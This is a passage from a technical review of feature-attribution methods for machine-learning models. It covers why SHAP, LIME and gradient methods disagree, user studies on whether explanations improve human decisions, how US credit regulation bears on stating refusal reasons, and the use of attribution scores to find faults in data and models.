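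On a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders (a negative rank correlation) for several defendants. The gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed much more. On news articles, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored whole regions, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

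Some of these measures are hard to interpret without knowing how random rankings would score. The COMPAS data has seven features, so when only the top five are compared, two random rankings have an average feature agreement of 5/7, or 0.71. Krishna and colleagues count anything below 0.75 as a non-trivial disagreement, so on this data the measure barely separates good agreement from chance. Rank agreement has the opposite problem of being too strict, because a feature that is one position off counts as a mismatch. If two methods rank the same 11 words in the same order, except that one moves the top word to the bottom, their rank agreement is zero.

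To find out how people choose between conflicting explanations, the team showed five pairs to 25 participants, 12 of whom had also taken part in the interviews. The team picked pairs that disagreed strongly, all explaining predictions from the COMPAS network. Participants who saw a disagreement chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time when it was one of the options, and gradient × input 7.0% of the time. The most common reasons they gave were that a method had better theory behind it or was more recent (33%), that its explanation fitted their intuition (32%), and that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%).

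Only the appeal to theory has much to do with faithfulness, and even that depends on whether the theory covers the user's question. Choosing by intuition is riskier because it favours whichever explanation makes the model look sensible. One interviewee recalled a loan refusal where one method showed bankruptcy counting towards the denial and another showed it counting against the denial. The interviewee thought the prediction could be trusted with the first explanation but not with the second. If the model did treat bankruptcy as a point in the applicant's favour, choosing the first explanation because it is more intuitive would hide that fault.

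In a survey by Krishna and colleagues, 14 people said that they had encountered disagreements between methods in their own work. Twelve of them (86%) resolve the disagreements with ad hoc rules or don't know how to resolve them, though the exact percentage means little with so few people. The other two suggested measuring the explanations' fidelity to the model.

### Different questions or wrong answers?

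Two methods can disagree because they answer different questions, in which case both may be right. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, tested this on simulated data, where they knew each feature's true effect. One of their examples has the outcome $x_1 + x_2 + x_3^2 + x_4$ plus noise, where $x_2$ has an average of 2 and $x_3$ is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 2. For a model that has learned this function exactly, the scores at $x_2 = 2$ and $x_3 = 1$ would be:

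| Method | Score of $x_2$ | Score of $x_3$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 1 | 2 |
| Gradient × input | 2 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients, reference of zero | 2 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, reference at the average input | 0 | 0.75 |
| Marginal SHAP | 0 | 0 |

Four of the five rows are correct, but they measure different things. The gradient describes small changes, and the last three rows measure the effect of each value compared with zero, with the average input, and with the average effect. The last two rows differ for $x_3$ because its average input is 0.5, whose square is 0.25, while the average of its squares is 1. Gradient × input should measure the rise from zero, but it gives 2 for $x_3$ when the actual rise is 1. It assumes that the slope at the input holds all the way back to zero, which is false for a curve.

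A larger simulation by Koenen and Wright supports the same conclusion. For each of 12 features, they calculated the correlation between the scores and the true effects over 1,000 test cases, and repeated this with 200 networks. Correlation ignores constant shifts, so if the effects are additive, a method isn't penalised for its choice of reference. When numeric features were standardised and each category had its own column, the scores from DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and the Shapley methods all correlated strongly with the true effects. Gradient × input did well on linear effects but much less well on curved ones. A version of LRP that gives positive and negative contributions different weights was unreliable beyond simple linear effects.

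Plain gradients did badly on this test, as expected, because they don't measure the size of an effect. But they did well at finding which 10 of 20 features affected the outcome at all, even with little training data, and were almost perfect for linear effects. Deep SHAP with the RevealCancel rule was the most reliable of the other methods. Methods with a single reference did noticeably worse, perhaps because any value that equals the reference gets a score of zero.

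Koenen and Wright conclude that different baselines cause most of the disagreement. When they repeated the COMPAS comparison, the rankings conflicted again. But for a given feature, the scores from most methods other than plain gradients rose and fell together across defendants.

But their simulations leave out two likely causes of disagreement, because the features were uncorrelated and did not interact. When features interact, methods can disagree even if they use the same reference. For example, integrated gradients and the Shapley value give different attributions for a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. When features are correlated, marginal and conditional SHAP would also differ. Matching the references is therefore a sensible first step when two methods conflict, but it won't always remove the conflict.

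### Do the scores improve decisions?

Even a faithful explanation may not help the person who reads it. In the study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues that compared eight Shapley value functions, participants reviewed cases from five datasets on fraud, credit, income and maternal health. They saw the model's risk score, the raw data, a bar chart of the four features with the largest scores, and short reasons such as "Age value of 70 is high". For comparison, some cases had no explanation. Participants then decided whether each case was a risk, and rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation. Only 5 of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts.

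The odds of a correct decision with each value function were between 0.76 and 1.19 times the odds without an explanation. None of these differences was statistically significant, though the margins of error allow for a modest benefit or harm. Three value functions, including conditional SHAP, clearly raised confidence, multiplying the odds of a higher confidence rating by about 1.5 to 1.6. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a severe risk of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. Higher confidence is consistent with that risk but doesn't prove it. A more direct test would measure whether people followed the model more often when it was wrong.

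Standard metrics did not predict which explanations people would find useful. Replacing absent features with zeros gave the best result on the deletion test, yet participants were least likely to call those explanations clear. The value function with the best insertion result also produced the shortest effective lists of features, but participants found its explanations confusing too. These results are a good reason not to substitute such metrics for user testing. The metrics may still measure faithfulness, because an accurate description of a complicated model may well be confusing.

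One reason for the lack of benefit may be that people don't read the explanations closely. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked online participants to predict which university students would drop out. Participants chose an answer, saw the AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then chose again. In one round, which used SHAP scores, one explanation contained a hidden instruction to pick the wrong answer. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed the instruction.

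The hidden instruction appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so participants had little reason to read on. But they spent about three times as long on their final choice with a bar chart as with no explanation. Their average accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after they saw the AI's suggestion, but this average includes people who saw no explanation, so the suggestion alone may have caused the gain.

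Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of the AI's suggestion from that of its explanation by showing the suggestion first. The 27 participants solved visual puzzles, and the explanation was a heatmap or text written by a language model, not SHAP scores. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the suggestion and was 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence stayed flat after the suggestion and rose after the explanation. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely on the AI more, and much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong.

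Explanations do help in some tasks. When Cohen and colleagues switched to logic questions from a law school entrance test, people who read a language model's reasoning got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answer. The model was right 60% of the time. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses an experiment on spotting deceptive texts, in which all three kinds of explanation improved people's decisions. Explanations may help in these tasks because readers can check an argument against the question. They can't check a SHAP score of +0.3 for age in the same way unless they already know how age should matter.

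Doctors seem to want a clinical explanation of a system's advice. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), 63 surgeons and physicians made decisions about blood products before surgery. They were more willing to accept a system's advice when it came with a clinical explanation than when it came with SHAP scores or no explanation. The experiment did not address whether the advice was right, and accepting it is only desirable when it is.

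Disagreement between methods may also matter less to doctors than to data scientists. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, showed conflicting explanations to 14 intensive-care doctors and nurses, who weren't much concerned as long as the alert was accurate. They would examine the patient anyway. But all the alerts in the study were correct, so it didn't test whether a bad explanation would help anyone catch a false alert.

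### Reasons for refusing credit

Rejected loan applicants can't inspect the model, but in the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give the specific principal reasons for a refusal or tell applicants how to request them. Saying that the applicant's credit score was too low isn't enough. The official commentary adds that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and that the reasons must relate only to factors the scoring system actually used. Conditional SHAP is therefore a poor fit, because it can assign importance to features that the model ignores.

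The commentary accepts two ways to choose the reasons for a points-based score, and any other method with substantially similar results. The lender can look for the factors where the applicant's points fall furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for applicants who only just passed. For a score that simply adds up points, these shortfalls are exactly the marginal SHAP scores with two different sets of background data. They can give different main reasons:

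| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, all applicants | Average, just passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 20 | 30 | 28 |
| Payment history | 25 | 32 | 36 |

Income is the larger shortfall compared with all applicants (10 points against 7 for payment history), but payment history is the larger one compared with those who just passed (11 against 8). The commentary allows both answers. It doesn't discuss SHAP or say how to divide the credit when factors interact, so a lender with a more complex model has to argue that its method is similar enough.

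Retraining the model can also change the reasons, as it did for many rejected applicants in Caraker and colleagues' simulated lending data. Suppose two income measures are almost interchangeable, and an applicant is two standard deviations below average on both. One training run gives the measures weights of 1.5 and 0.5, so their scores are −3 and −1. Another run swaps the weights, which swaps the scores. If debt scores −2 in both models and the lender reports the two lowest scores as reasons, the applicant will be told about debt and the first income measure under one model, and debt and the second income measure under the other.

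Each notice would still accurately describe the model that made the decision, as the commentary calls for, while an average over all the training runs might not. But an applicant who improves the one measure on the notice and reapplies may find that it has little weight in a retrained model. Reporting the two measures together as "income" solves the problem in this example, since their total is −4 in both models. If the notice lists four reasons without ranking them, a swap between the top two doesn't change the notice.

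### Finding faults in data and models

Using the scores is easier to defend when someone will check the conclusions drawn from them. In their 2019 paper on tree models, Lundberg and colleagues used SHAP to monitor a model that predicts how long hospital procedures take. They divided the model's error, instead of its output, among the features and plotted each feature's share over time. To test the approach, they swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through the data. The plot for one of the rooms changed visibly, although the overall error did not.

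The plots also revealed a fault that nobody had planted, a temporary corruption of the hospital's data that had gone unnoticed. It caused a brief, sharp rise in the error due to the general anaesthesia feature. DeepLIFT scores similarly exposed the Tn5 enzyme's cutting preferences in DNA data.

In both cases the scores only had to show where to look, and other evidence could then confirm the fault. Scores with the wrong size, or even the wrong sign, might have been enough. A false alarm wastes some of an engineer's time, whereas a wrong reason on a refusal letter may lead an applicant to fix the wrong thing. A developer who sees nothing odd in the scores can't conclude that the model is free of such faults, because SHAP gave only part of the credit to the signals planted in the bird photographs.
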